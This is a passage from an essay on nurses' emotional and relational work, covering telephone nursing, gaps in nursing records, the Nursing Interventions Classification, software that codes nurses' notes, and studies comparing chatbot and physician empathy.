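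*The telephone nursing dialogue process* (Gustafsson and Wahlberg, 2023) reviews 62 articles on telephone nursing, most of them Swedish, which describe in detail how nurses listen and talk to callers. Nurses adjust the pace and tone of their voices to the situation. They make small sounds such as "Mhm" to show that they are listening, and they pay attention to the caller's breathing and to background noise. They may ask a caller to make a particular movement and say whether it hurts. Some nurses touch the place on their own body where they think the caller's symptom is while checking the location with the caller. The caller can't see this, but it helps the nurse picture what the caller means.

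Tone can matter more than words. For *Creating a Safety Net*, Wärdig and Hultsjö (2026) interviewed 22 psychiatric nursing staff in Sweden who assess suicide risk by telephone. The staff said they could not separate what a patient said from how the patient said it. A calm voice could increase their concern because it might mean that the patient had decided to die, while patients who used strong words and expressed intense emotion did not always intend to die. Someone who read only plain transcripts of both kinds of call could worry about the wrong patient. The interviews can't show how often the staff judged correctly.

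The Swedish staff felt more confident with patients they already knew, because they could tell a lasting difficulty from a new one. With a stranger, they sometimes had to skim the records and form a quick impression, which one of them found very stressful. Earlier relational work, often done in person, therefore made up for some of what was lost over the telephone.

Other losses were harder to make up for. *Identified obstacles and prerequisites in telenurses’ work environment* notes that telephone nurses can't follow up their callers, so they miss the feedback that ward nurses get every day. A nurse who calms a caller may never find out whether it lasted. In *To feel emotional concern*, nurses said they felt uncertain because they couldn't see callers. They also said that callers' emotions carried over to them and stayed in their thoughts, so a voice alone evidently conveys enough feeling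 to upset the listener.

Telephone nurses leave some things out for reasons other than the telephone. In *Is there something wrong?*, Suzanne Smith (2008) studied recorded calls to NHS Direct from parents whose babies wouldn't stop crying. The nurses used software that prompted them with questions, including one about how well the parent was coping. They relied on the medical questions to rule out an emergency, but rarely asked openly about coping, a question they considered safe to skip or approach indirectly. The emotional work was in the script, but the nurses avoided it, perhaps because they weren't sure how to respond to a bad answer.

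Nurses lose more when they move from speech to writing. In *Reconfiguring clinical communication in the electronic counselling context*, nurses who exchanged written messages with patients missed tone of voice as well as faces and posture. One said of reading patients' moods, "I cannot do that between the lines." A chatbot that exchanges typed messages lacks the same cues. A telephone agent that can analyse a caller's tone and vary its own has roughly the same means of communication as NHS Direct nurses had.

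Those nurses comforted people by telephone, so the lack of a body doesn't by itself mean a telephone agent can't. But the nurses had spent years seeing patients in person, and they used that experience to imagine their callers. Software would have to get the equivalent from somewhere else.

### What language models learn from

The text that general-purpose language models learn from includes nursing textbooks, nurses' memoirs, novels and online forums where patients describe their time in hospital. Some criticism of these models seems to assume that they learn only from nurses' charts, from which they could learn that nurses reassure anxious patients but very little about how. A patient who posts about the nurse who sat down with her before her operation may explain what she was afraid of and why his sitting down helped. Her chart would contain neither, and the nurse himself might not know.

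Published research on comforting is also text, and a model can learn from it as readily as from any other writing. This research includes Wu's transcripts, the account of when "sweetheart" works and the list of what telephone nurses do with their voices. The capability argument's first premise, that words cannot express what makes this work succeed, is therefore doubtful for much of what nurses say and when they say it. The argument would be stronger if it relied on what happens at the bedside, including touch and the judgement of when to speak.

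Writing about care has its own gaps. People tend to write about a nurse they will never forget or one they want to complain about, and seldom about a nurse's ordinary pause that let them finish a sentence. Some patients are unlikely to write about their stay, including the people with dementia in Bridgstock and colleagues' recordings, small children, and people who die in hospital. A model's training data will include plenty about such patients, but mostly from relatives and staff.

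Some models also learn from recorded speech, which contains the tone and timing that ordinary writing leaves out, but recordings of nurses at work are scarce. Sundler, Östman and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing methodological guidance for audio- and video-based observational studies of communication*, cite a review of 175 video studies in healthcare. About four fifths concerned communication between patients and clinicians, and only 39 of those included nurses. The collections are also small. Bridgstock and colleagues, for example, used less than 15 hours of recordings. Researchers often can't share their recordings, and Pilnick and colleagues withheld theirs for ethical reasons. A model that speaks soothingly probably learned this from people who weren't nursing anyone. That may not matter much for tone, since people also calm one another outside hospitals, but it could matter for detecting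 when a calm voice is a bad sign.

Touch is even harder to learn from text or sound. Language models can now control robots to some extent, so a system built on one could be given hands. If the results on robots and objects hold up, a machine's touch might ease a patient's pain about as well as a person's but relieve anxiety somewhat less. The machine would also have to reach for someone's wrist at the right moment, and the research on 20-minute massages offers little guidance on when that is.

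## What nursing records leave out

A language model can learn about comforting from novels and patients' forums, but a manager who wants to know what nurses did on a ward last month will probably read the ward's records. The most direct way to find what those records omit is to watch nurses work and then compare what they did with what they wrote.

De Marinis, Piredda and colleagues (2010), in *If it is not recorded, it has not been done!*, compared the care nurses gave in an Italian hospital with the care recorded. They observed the care of 21 consecutive patients who had major abdominal surgery, during the day shifts of the first six days in hospital. After each observation, they briefly interviewed the nurse to make sure they had understood what they saw. They then checked the patients' records and found 40 per cent of the activities they had observed (37 per cent of the assessments and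 45 per cent of the interventions).

How much nurses recorded depended heavily on the kind of work. They recorded 47 per cent of technical interventions but only 3 per cent of educational ones, such as explaining to a patient how to look after a wound at home. They recorded 38 per cent of their assessments of physical needs and none of their assessments of what a patient needed to learn.

*Patterns of communicating care and caring in the intensive care unit* (Al-Shamaly, 2021) cites a study by Inan and Dinç in which critical care nurses' records matched 77.6 per cent of the hygiene care they gave, but only 3 per cent of the teaching. These results include no separate figure for emotional support. Teaching is the nearest category, because it also consists mostly of talk and leaves nothing for the next shift to see. Comforting may be recorded somewhat more often than teaching, since a colleague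 taking over needs to know that a patient is distressed, but it is unlikely to be recorded as often as washing.

De Marinis and colleagues also found that nurses recorded a smaller share of their work on days when they did more of it. Anyone who compared a quiet day with a busy one from the records alone would therefore underestimate the difference. The study was small and is now old, but its main figure may overstate how much nurses usually record, because they may chart more carefully when they know someone is watching.

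### A scale for attunement in notes

Researchers in mental health nursing have looked more closely at emotional work, though they have mostly read notes without observing the care. Myklebust and Bjørkly (2019), in *Development and reliability testing*, built a scale for this purpose from about 1,050 excerpts of notes on 20 patients in Norway. It concerns attunement, which means grasping what a patient is feeling and responding so that the patient feels understood. A rater takes each note through four steps:

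1. Does the note describe the patient's experience or feelings? If it doesn't, scoring stops.
2. How good or bad was the experience? There are four grades, from very uncomfortable to very positive.
3. Does the note describe both what staff did about it and how the patient responded? Scoring stops if either is missing, or if staff dealt only with the practical side of the problem.
4. How well did staff attune to the patient? There are again four grades, from failed to successful.

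One example reaches only the third step. A man was anxious, asked for medicine, got it and felt less troubled. Staff had helped him, but nobody had invited him to talk about what was wrong. Another gets the highest grade. A woman under mechanical restraint was furious and rejected the staff who tried to talk to her. A different nurse came over calmly and took her hand without speaking. The woman soon calmed down, and the nurse gave her time to talk about her sadness and anger.

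"Anxious, reassured" would pass the first step, because it names a feeling, and would probably count as uncomfortable at the second. It would fail at the third because "reassured" could refer to what the nurse did or to how the woman felt afterwards, and one word can hardly describe both. The nurse could have written: "Anxious; her husband had a bad time after surgery here. Sat with her and said I'd be on the ward when she came back. She talked about him and seemed calmer." This version would pass, and it takes only about thirty words and no special vocabulary.

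The scale therefore requires less writing than it first appears to, but its criteria for what counts are stricter. Staff get credit for relational work only if it responds to something the patient was feeling at the time, so the dialysis nurse who has known a man for six years would score nothing on a calm morning. On some shifts no such response occurs, so even with perfect record-keeping, many notes would not reach the final step.

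A high grade also reflects only the writer's account. The woman under restraint might have described the same quarter of an hour quite differently.

### Results from Norway and Spain

In *The quality and quantity of staff-patient interactions as recorded by staff* (2019), Myklebust and Bjørkly applied the scale to 3,858 randomly chosen excerpts from the records of 90 patients, some from an acute psychiatric ward and others from an open inpatient centre. Staff had written all the notes before they heard about the research. In *The Nurse-Patient Relationship in Nursing Documentation* (2024), Pérez-Toribio, Moreno-Poyato and colleagues applied a Spanish version to 1,714 notes about 44 patients in five acute mental health units.

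| What the note described | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's experience | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| The experience and something staff did about it | 19.4% | 27.7% |
| The experience, what staff did and the patient's response, fully enough to judge attunement | 7.6% | 12.0% |

In both countries, the largest drop is between the first row and the second. Staff usually recorded how the patient was but not what they did in response. A reader of such notes would learn that a ward had many unhappy patients, and might wonder whether staff had done anything to help them.

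In Norway, the writer's level of education made little difference, but the shift made more. Night staff described patients' experiences less often than day staff, but when they did, they were more likely to include both their own approach and the patient's response. Perhaps a conversation with a frightened patient stands out more at night, when there is less other work.

Of the 294 Norwegian excerpts that reached the last step, slightly more than half described attunement that had failed or partly failed, and only two described full success. Spanish nurses reported partial success in 80.5 per cent of the notes that reached that step. They may have been better at attunement, or less willing to record their failures. The patients also differed. Those in Spain had volunteered for the study, and the researchers excluded anyone under mechanical restraint, while the Norwegian sample included patients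 whom staff could restrain or seclude.

The percentages are less exact than their decimal places imply. Two people independently scored 90 of the Norwegian excerpts, and their agreement was 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but the confidence interval ran from below zero to 1. One researcher then scored the full sample, consulting a colleague along the way. Even so, only a great many scoring errors could have reduced a true majority to 7.6 per cent.

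Pérez-Toribio and colleagues also matched the Spanish nurses' records to the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), a standard list of nursing actions. Of the 1,250 interventions recorded, 62.6 per cent were giving medicine by mouth, 10.4 per cent recreation, 6.1 per cent active listening, 4.3 per cent emotional support and 1.1 per cent anxiety reduction. Although these units treat people in mental distress, nurses recorded giving medicine by mouth more than five times as often as the last three combined.

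Part of that imbalance may come from how the interventions were counted. The researchers found an intervention in 1,250 notes, and the totals for the individual interventions also add up to 1,250, so each note seems to have been counted only once. A nurse who listened to someone for ten minutes while handing over a tablet could appear in the figures only as having handed over a tablet.

### Care plans and free text

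Hospital records usually give nurses more than one place to write, and what they write depends partly on the place. For *How is individualized nursing care documented in nursing records of cancer patients* (2025), Hynnekleiv, Giske and Heggdal read the records of 29 deceased patients who had stayed in cancer wards at three Norwegian hospitals. Each record had free-text progress notes (707 in total) and a care plan, which nurses assembled largely from standard diagnoses and interventions.

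The care plans dealt mainly with treatment, symptoms and equipment. For a young man in his last days, a nurse had specified the type of infusion pump but written nothing about him or his family. A woman starting chemotherapy for her second cancer had a much more thorough plan, which covered her fear that the nausea from her earlier treatment would return but left out any other worries she had about being ill again. The researchers also found the same diagnoses and interventions, and some of the same supposedly individual wording, in other patients' plans.

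The progress notes were different. One nurse wrote about an exhausted man who was using much of his strength to get to the bathroom. She remembered from an earlier admission that he was shy and liked to manage private things himself. He refused a catheter, so she suggested that a male colleague help, and he agreed to let a man fit a less invasive device. Another note warned that a dying man's wife needed about an hour to reach the hospital, so staff should phone her early.

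These notes contain relational knowledge in a form that a night-shift nurse who didn't know the patient could use. But they were exceptions. Hynnekleiv and colleagues found them in only some of the records and did not count them.

Free text doesn't guarantee detail either. Over six months, Al-Shamaly observed 35 nurses in an Australian intensive care unit for 1,632 hours and read their notes. The nurses recorded much of their care as "all care attended to". They usually recorded touching a patient to calm them as "psychological support given". One nurse said colleagues understood this to mean sitting down, listening and helping the patient to feel comfortable. Another said that a request for "tender loving care" in the notes warned the next shift that someone was fragile and distressed.

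These nurses had a code that worked reasonably well among themselves, but an outsider reading the same words couldn't tell whether they meant two minutes or forty. The code also doesn't show why a patient improved. Al-Shamaly watched a nurse hold a patient's hand and talk to him while he fidgeted with his tube, and the nurse pointed out afterwards that his blood pressure and heart rate had fallen. Intensive care charts normally include both readings, so a doctor reviewing them would see that the man had settled, but might credit the sedative.

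### Why nurses leave it out

Nurses in these studies most readily blame a lack of time. One nurse in the Australian unit thought it would help to write down how they cared for patients, but said that nobody would read a long note and that writing it took time away from care. The busy days in Italy fit this explanation. But nurses also spend time on records that add nothing. Another Australian nurse complained of colleagues who documented the same thing eight times. For *Caring for Patients and Technological Competency*, Krel and Vrbnjak (2025) interviewed 11 nurses in four Slovenian hospitals about their electronic record system. In the hospitals still testing it, nurses had to enter everything on paper as well.

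The Slovenian nurses also criticised the forms. The designers had based the system on old paper documents that dealt mainly with physical needs. One nurse said they recorded baths, feeding and wound dressings, but covered social and psychological matters "only partially". Another described a patient whose record showed staff turning him only onto his left side. He had refused to lie on his right, but nobody had recorded this, so the chart looked like evidence of neglect. Ready-made phrases also leave out detail about the patient. *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities*, a study of gallbladder surgery patients in South Korea, found that most notes used similar statements and contained very little free text about the individual.

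Many nurses have also learned that comforting patients doesn't belong in a record. An Australian nurse said documentation was about "recording objective facts, which is what we are taught to do". Myklebust, Bjørkly and Råheim (2018), in *Nursing documentation in inpatient psychiatry*, held focus groups with staff from two Norwegian psychiatric wards. The staff gave priority to neutral observations that would help with diagnosis, and the researchers concluded that the recording system turned them into distant observers of their patients. That would explain the drop between the first two rows of the table, since a distant observer reports that a patient was upset but has no reason to mention themselves.

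Not all nurses leave out subjective information. One nurse in the Australian unit, who had trained in the Philippines, had learned to record it as well, partly for legal reasons, and wrote everything down in case a patient or family complained. Her colleagues also thought about legal risk, but one of them concluded that nurses must be very careful about what they document. Legal caution can therefore make a nurse write more or less, depending on whether she is more afraid of leaving something out or of writing something that might be used against her.

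Finally, nurses may not think of listening as something they did. An Australian nurse said colleagues don't write that they listened to patients or held their hands, because they take it for granted as part of care. Pérez-Toribio and colleagues give the same explanation for why active listening rarely appeared in the Spanish notes. Some of the Australian nurses thought personal contact didn't merit recording because nobody could prove it improved health. This reasoning is partly circular, since researchers who work from records can't test the effect of something nobody records.

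If habit and training are much of the problem, teaching staff to write differently should help. *Healthcare Professionals' Documentation in Supported Accommodation for People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities* (Myklebust, Ramstad and Vatnar, 2024) describes an attempt to do this in a Norwegian home with six residents and 18 staff, most of them healthcare assistants or workers without formal training. Staff attended one session, which used examples from their own notes. The share of notes describing a resident's experience rose from 21.3 per cent in the three months before the session to 26.7 per cent in the three months after. Descriptions of practical help in response to that experience rose from 0.9 to 8.5 per cent. Full accounts of an interaction started at 2 per cent and did not increase significantly.

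The study had no comparison group, and one of the researchers managed the home, ran the session and scored the notes. The modest result is still believable. Staff who have just learned that their manager wants more about residents' experiences will find it easiest to add what they did about a problem. Describing how the resident responded takes more thought, particularly when the resident doesn't speak.

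### What the missing entries can prove

A blank in a record can mean that nobody wrote the care down or that nobody gave it. A missing record of comforting is especially ambiguous, because nurses on short-staffed wards often skip it. Myklebust and Bjørkly acknowledge that they did not observe any care, so they can't say how much attunement took place on the wards whose notes they read. Observers in the Italian study saw the care happen, so they could distinguish unrecorded care from care that was never given. However, they did this for teaching and technical work rather than for comforting.

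The studies give good support to the records argument's premise that descriptions of nursing omit much of its emotional and relational work. The support is stronger for the general pattern, that records cover physical tasks more fully than talk, than for any particular percentage. The studies give less support to the argument's other premise, that managers plan from such descriptions. One example comes from the Slovenian interviews, in which a nurse said that hospitals still set staffing levels by a classification of patients last calculated in 1990, and others thought that the electronic records were too incomplete to correct it. Healy (2025), in *Using ethnomethodology to explore how nurses, in an acute setting, make sense*, shadowed nurses on two surgical wards and warns that using electronic records as the only measure of nursing could hide the rest of its value.

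This evidence gives the capability argument much less support. That argument holds only if the missing work is impossible to put into words, and Hynnekleiv and colleagues come close to that view when they write that caring seems too complex to capture in text. But their own material mainly supports a narrower conclusion, that the standard terms in the care plans captured little of the patients as people. A nurse writing in an empty text box conveyed a man's shyness, his exhaustion and a tactful way of helping him.

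Difficulty in describing interactions is unlikely to be the general reason staff leave them out of their notes. *The relevance of professional-patient interactions in progress notes* (2018), a shorter account of the Norwegian focus group research, reports that staff told interviewers about difficult situations in which they had used considerable skill to attune to a patient. They could describe these encounters but had not given priority to writing them down.

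A note can record attunement even when it happens without speech. In the home for people with profound intellectual disabilities, a resident called Fred refused his dinner, grew restless and kept making the sign for his day centre. A member of staff showed him a picture of the person who would take him there the next day, and he went to eat. The staff member who recorded this in a few plain sentences didn't explain how anyone knew that Fred was worried about who would take him. A new colleague might not have guessed that, but after reading the note could try the picture the next time Fred refused his dinner.

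Writing more such notes could leave nurses less time to sit with patients. A thirty-word entry about the woman on the surgical ward would take a nurse a little under a minute to type, or less with software that turns speech into notes. Typing one for each of eight frightened patients would take six or seven minutes, about as long as the nurse might otherwise have spent sitting with another patient.

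## Naming and classifying invisible work

A nurse with no time to write about a frightened patient can still pick a label from a list. The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), the list used in the Spanish study, was designed to get hospitals to recognise work that their records had left out. In 1992, the year NIC first appeared, the nursing leaders June Clark and Norma Lang argued that nurses can't control, teach, study or get paid for work that has no name.

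### How the Iowa team built the list

Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek led the project at the University of Iowa. Their team drafted a list of what nurses do and separated interventions from the smaller activities that make them up. A network of nursing researchers then narrowed the list and checked it with surveys and focus groups, while nurses at test sites tried out the categories and suggested new ones. *Classifying Nursing Work* (Bowker, Star and Spasser, 2001) describes the original system as some 336 interventions, grouped into six domains and 26 classes. Each entry has a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list.

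The list also reflected what the team thought outsiders would take seriously. They left leech therapy out of the first edition, although research supported it, because they feared critics would use its medieval associations against them. By the second edition they felt secure enough to add it. They included "culture brokerage", which means mediating between a patient's culture and the hospital's, only after Toni Tripp-Reimer had described it in the research literature as something nurses already did. Work that nurses did every day could stay off the list because nobody had published on it.

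The eighth edition of the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) has 614 interventions in 30 classes and seven domains, according to the University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Overview*. They range from Acid-Base Management to Anxiety Reduction, and some, such as Supply Chain Management, take place away from the patient. The first two editions omitted administrative work because the team thought it more urgent to show that nursing was a hands-on clinical discipline. The same preference affects what Allen calls organising work. In *The Invisible Work of Nurses*, she notes that the profession rarely includes this work in public claims about its role, and that people take it for granted until something goes wrong.

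### Humour as a nursing intervention

The entry for "humor" in the second edition shows how much a label can specify. It defines the intervention as helping a patient to "perceive, appreciate, and express what is funny, amusing, or ludicrous". The purposes include establishing relationships, relieving tension and coping with painful feelings.

The entry then lists fifteen activities. The nurse should find out what kinds of humour the patient likes, whether they usually laugh or smile, and when in the day they are most receptive. The nurse should avoid sensitive subjects and stop if the humour isn't working. One suggestion the nurse might make is that the patient picture a forbidding authority figure in underwear. The entry also advises against using humour with cognitively impaired patients, which many staff on dementia wards would probably dispute.

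The entry treats humour as something a nurse does on purpose, with an assessment beforehand and a check afterwards, though people usually regard it as part of a cheerful personality. It covers only humour for the patient's benefit, so it leaves out most of the joking among colleagues that helped Bolton's gynaecology nurses get through a shift.

A nurse using the "humor" entry still has to think of the joke and judge when to make it. The entry does not specify whether sarcasm counts or how small a remark is worth charting. Nurses mostly joke while doing something else, so it is also hard to tell when the intervention starts and ends. A nurse who charts "humor" may have made a passing remark about the food or spent half an hour with a miserable teenager.

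The nurse on the surgical ward would probably choose the label "Anxiety Reduction". This is clearer than "reassured" because it can only refer to what he did, and a researcher could count its use across a hundred hospitals. But the evening shift would learn nothing from it about the woman's husband.

### Discarded notes and the price of the room

Bowker and Star, who study how classifications shape the work they describe, attended the Iowa team's meetings and interviewed many of the nurses. Bowker and colleagues report that when a patient went home, hospitals destroyed the nursing records first. A standard 1990 textbook on medical records explains that some hospitals removed the nurses' notes after discharge to make files less bulky, stored them somewhere less accessible until the deadline for lawsuits had passed, and then destroyed them.

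Few people outside nursing had a reason to object. Doctors considered the notes irrelevant to medical research, and accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. One nurse who had worked under this arrangement said, "I am not a bed!" Nurses also contributed to the gap. As early as 1917, a writer complained that whenever a meeting discussed record-keeping, some agitated nurse would ask if she was expected to neglect her patients to write about them.

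Bowker and colleagues argue that naming and classifying invisible work matters more once hospitals run on linked information systems, because nobody can evaluate or reward work that the systems don't represent. They quote the remark that "numbers beats no numbers every time", and accept that this is true even of poor numbers.

They also point out that any list people treat as complete is hard to challenge, because a critic needs records of the missing work to show that something was left out, and the records contain only what the list names. According to the Iowa college's overview, the entire classification "captures the expertise of all nurses". A manager who believed that might assume that a nurse with nothing charted between ten and half past had been idle. In this respect, a good list may be worse than a bad one for work that the records leave out, because fewer people will suspect that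 anything is missing.

Using the list also caused problems. Nurses at one test site, who had to learn NIC and a new computer system at the same time, said it was like having to speak the language of a foreign country, with a new country every day. They felt they had gone from experts to novices. The team also suspected that nurses chose labels already on the screen instead of searching for the right one. If so, counts of those labels would partly reflect the screen's design.

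### Why the team left the steps open

Recorded work is easier to monitor and to split up, and Bowker and colleagues warn that hospitals might then reassign the parts of nursing that look unskilled. The Iowa team knew of this danger and limited the detail in response. A hospital that adopts NIC must keep the labels and definitions unchanged but may make modest changes to the activities, and the team did not write step-by-step procedures for them. Rossi Mori, in *Nursing terminology*, lists 8,110 activities from the 1996 edition, so the entries are not brief, but they leave much to the nurse's judgment. One reads "Calculate appropriate fluid needs and administer intravenous fluids, as indicated".

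The team had practical reasons for this restraint. Practices vary between hospitals, and nurses wanted to keep using their own judgement about how to do their work. The nurses and administrators who had to adopt the list would have resisted a fully specified one, which would also have shown managers exactly what to check.

However, a manager can reassign a task without knowing its steps. A label, a time and a minimum qualification are enough, and the Iowa team supplied those as well. *Estimated Time and Educational Requirements to Perform NIC Interventions* (Bulechek and Dochterman, 2003) reports ratings by small groups of team members for all 486 interventions in the third edition. (Dochterman is McCloskey's later name.) The groups estimated that half of the interventions took 30 minutes or less and that 21 per cent took more than an hour. More than 70 per cent needed a registered nurse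 with basic education, and 16 per cent needed one with further training. The remaining 14 per cent, or about 68 interventions, were suitable for nursing assistants, practical nurses or technicians.

In *Determining Cost of Nursing Interventions*, Dochterman, Bulechek and colleagues (2001) had already explained how to turn such ratings into a cost for each intervention, which they hoped would help in contracting for nursing services. The eighth edition still includes a part on time and education, according to the publisher's table of contents reproduced by the bookseller Wisepress (2023).

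Either side of a staffing dispute could use the ratings. A director of nursing could point out that experts judged 86 per cent of the listed interventions to need a registered nurse, and a finance director could ask why registered nurses spend any time on the other 14 per cent. Both would be relying on estimates by people who had helped write the list and had not timed anyone. The estimates also suit some work better than others. If a nurse jokes with a patient during a fifteen-minute dressing change, the hospital has no separate time to cost for the joking.

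### Whether naming leads to counting

In *Letter to the Editor on "Classifying Nursing Work"*, McKenna (2004), then head of a nursing school in Northern Ireland, objected to classifying nursing work at all. He thought that much of what nurses do cannot be measured. He asked how anyone could quantify compassion, and whether touching a patient ten times was twice as effective as touching them five times.

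His main example is a manager who sees a nurse sitting by a bed and talking. The manager hears only conversation, which someone cheaper could provide, but the nurse may be counselling a distressed patient or teaching him about his medicine. A nurse taking a pulse may also be looking at the patient's skin and reassuring him. McKenna feared that if nurses adopted systems that favour countable work, people would stop seeing the rest as nursing. Unqualified assistants would take over at the bedside, and nurses would become "technological architects of care".

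In *Reply by Bowker, Spasser to McKenna on "Classifying Nursing Work"*, Bowker and Spasser (2004) answered that by visibility they had meant recognition, which does not entail measurement. They wanted patients, doctors and administrators to know the work existed and to value it. They asked whether hospitals should keep including a nurse's touch in the room charge, along with the television and the air conditioning. But they agreed with McKenna that people can use even a sound classification to break up nursing and deskill it.

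The reply is logically right, since a hospital can list "emotional support" without counting anything, but in practice listing and counting have been hard to separate. The Iowa college itself recommends NIC for measuring productivity and for reimbursement, and the team began estimating times and costs within ten years of the first edition.

McKenna's example weakens his case, though. The manager in it underestimates the nurse because the counselling looks like chat, and leaving it unnamed would not correct that. A label might at least prompt the manager to ask what the nurse was doing.

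### Care as a natural gift

Managers mistake skilled conversation for chat, and so do other people. Star and Strauss describe nurses as visible workers whose work is taken for granted. This is partly because many people expect women to be kind and available, so they regard a nurse's kindness as part of her character and see no reason to pay extra for it. The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) contradicts this view by defining an intervention as a treatment "based upon clinical judgment and knowledge".

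Johnson (2015), in *The business of care*, found care workers who held the same view of themselves. She studied Oakwood, her name for a private home for older people in the south of England where she had once worked. It belonged to an international company at the expensive end of the market. In 2012 she analysed its advertising, job descriptions and training manuals, then joined the week-long induction course as a new recruit, though everyone knew she was a researcher. She interviewed six of the recruits and six carers who had worked there for more than a year. Ten of the twelve were women.

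The company told its recruits that they had a "natural serving heart" and were "born to care". It described residents' hugs and families' thanks as benefits of the job, and its chief executive called them a "second paycheque". Many of the carers agreed. "I personally feel that what I do is natural, I don't have to try," said Jane, an experienced carer. The carers earned £234 for a 35-hour week, less than half the national median for full-time workers, and eleven of the twelve thought this was reasonable.

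Rachel was the exception, but she didn't object on behalf of the emotional work. She thought £7 an hour was fair for "basic care like talking to people and helping get them up", which was "much less than doing meds", because giving medication required training. Others reasoned similarly. Three said they would expect more pay with a care qualification, and four said they would if they trained as medical technicians.

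Johnson concludes that carers who regarded their emotional labour as natural undervalued it. That is plausible, but people with few other jobs open to them may also tell an interviewer that their pay is fair, and the study covered only one, unusual home. The belief also did not make the carers compliant in every way. The three most attached to residents were also the most sceptical of the company. They defended residents' interests more readily than their own, complaining that the company rushed residents out of bed or cut the time staff could spend with them.

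Rachel's comparison also shows a limit of naming. She already had a name for talking to people, but she valued giving medication more highly because staff had been trained to do it. By that standard, an entry for Active Listening will do little for nurses' pay unless employers also teach listening and require evidence that staff can do it.

### Software that codes nurses' notes

Nurses' reluctance to spend time on coding may matter less if software can do it. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this on free-text notes from an intensive care unit in a Beijing military hospital (*Automated Identification of Nursing Diagnoses and Interventions From Nursing Records*, 2026). They mainly used the Clinical Care Classification, which has 201 interventions and is more compact than NIC, and added NIC terms where the Classification had no match.

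The software cuts a note into short pieces. For each piece, it finds the five standard terms closest in meaning and the five closest examples from 1,500 notes that nursing students had already coded. It passes these to a language model, which assigns the codes. A note can receive more than one code.

Three senior nurses coded 100 other notes by hand and agreed on the right answers. With the best model, an average of 85 per cent of the intervention codes the software assigned to a note were correct, and it found 85 per cent of those the nurses had chosen. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.84 for interventions and 0.78 for nursing diagnoses, which take more inference. The same model scored only 0.02 on interventions without the retrieved terms and examples.

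The nurses also disagreed with each other. Before discussion, their agreement on interventions was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, so a current one would probably do better. However, the test covered only one unit and about half of the intervention codes, and an overall score doesn't show how well the software recognises emotional support. Li and colleagues want nurses to review the codes, partly because errors could distort workload estimates.

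Such software can make relational work easier to count when a nurse has mentioned it. It can assign several codes to one note, so it would record both the tablet and the listening, whereas the Spanish count seems to have allowed only one code per note.

However, it can't recover what a nurse left out of a note, and it discards much of the detail in the note. From "Anxious, reassured", it might produce one code for anxiety and another for emotional support. A fuller note about the husband's operation and the nurse's promise to be on the ward would probably produce the same two codes. If the hospital kept only the codes, the extra detail would be lost and the time the nurse spent writing it wasted. Careful Nursing's *Nursing Diagnosis-outcomes-interventions*, guidance from an Irish model of nursing practice, warns against using standard terms to save time when documenting care, without reference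 to how the individual patient responds.

Software that listened at the bedside could assign a code to reassurance that the nurse never wrote down. This would recover some of the missing relational work, but it would also give the hospital a record of every pause and careless remark, which is far more detail than the Iowa team wanted managers to have.

### Protecting the work or preparing it for automation

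Nurses who want to protect their emotional and relational work therefore face a dilemma. If they leave it unnamed, a hospital can remove it without noticing. But naming it creates a requirement that the hospital can assign either to nurses or, by contract, to a software company.

The Iowa team's compromise of naming the work but leaving the steps open made sense when the likely replacement was a cheaper worker. A hospital usually has to write down how to do a nurse's task before an assistant can take it over, but a language model needs less instruction. Given the definition of "humor" and a few facts about the patient, it can make up a joke, and drop the subject if the patient doesn't laugh. Vague entries still partly protect work that depends on being in the room, but for work a system can do by talking, they protect nurses less than they did in 1992.

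Leaving the work undescribed offers little protection either. At US West, designers automated the telephone operators' work without accounting for the unnamed help they gave callers. Describing that help improved the service, but it also made the automation work better.

Naming the work looks like a better risk for patients than leaving it unnamed. A hospital that lists comforting as a requirement has to decide who or what will provide it, and someone can object to the decision. Nurses have less reason to be confident, because their benefit depends on whether the hospital uses any time it saves for bedside care or to cut the staffing budget.

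## Experiments comparing machine and human empathy

Since 2023, researchers have run many narrow tests of whether software can comfort patients, usually by showing people written replies to a patient and asking how empathetic the replies are.

### Answers on a public forum

The best-known of these experiments used Reddit's AskDocs forum, where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer strangers' questions. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, picked 195 questions at random from those a doctor had answered in October 2022. That December they put the same questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals read each question with both replies, unsigned and in random order, and scored the "empathy or bedside manner" of each reply from 1 to 5. The raters came from a group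 of five, all of whom co-wrote the paper.

Raters judged 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to be empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. ChatGPT's replies were also four times as long, averaging 211 words to the doctors' 52. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor replied in about thirty words that it sounded fine, that the eye needed flushing and that Poison Control could help. ChatGPT opened with sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye and when to get help, and ended by saying blindness was unlikely. The doctor's reply scored 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT's scored 4.67.

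GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date, so these scores do not describe current models. They were also a poor measure of doctors' empathy, because volunteers typing quick answers to strangers are not trying to console them.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, compared the content of ChatGPT's and doctors' replies. Eleven research assistants, who didn't know a chatbot was involved, coded 65 of the 195 pairs of replies. ChatGPT's replies had more reassurance, validation of the patient's feelings and signs of listening. The largest difference was that the doctors seemed more hurried.

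Ruben and colleagues also print an exchange in which the doctor took more trouble. A 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta was "freaking out" after reading that people not treated for it in infancy live to 35 on average. The doctor explained that the figure applied to people who never get treatment, and added, "YOU are not a statistic." ChatGPT used more of the phrases that people associate with empathy. It called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and its treatment, and suggested talking to a mental health professional, but it never mentioned the figure that was frightening the patient.

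### Pooled results and newer models

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 comparisons of chatbots' and professionals' empathy from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot scored significantly higher in 13 of them, and both exceptions were in dermatology. Thirteen studies, all of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, gave usable numbers, and the chatbot's average advantage in these was 0.87 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would seem more empathetic than a randomly chosen professional's about 73 per cent of the time. GPT-4's advantage was 1.03, while GPT-3.5's was 0.51 and could have been due to chance.

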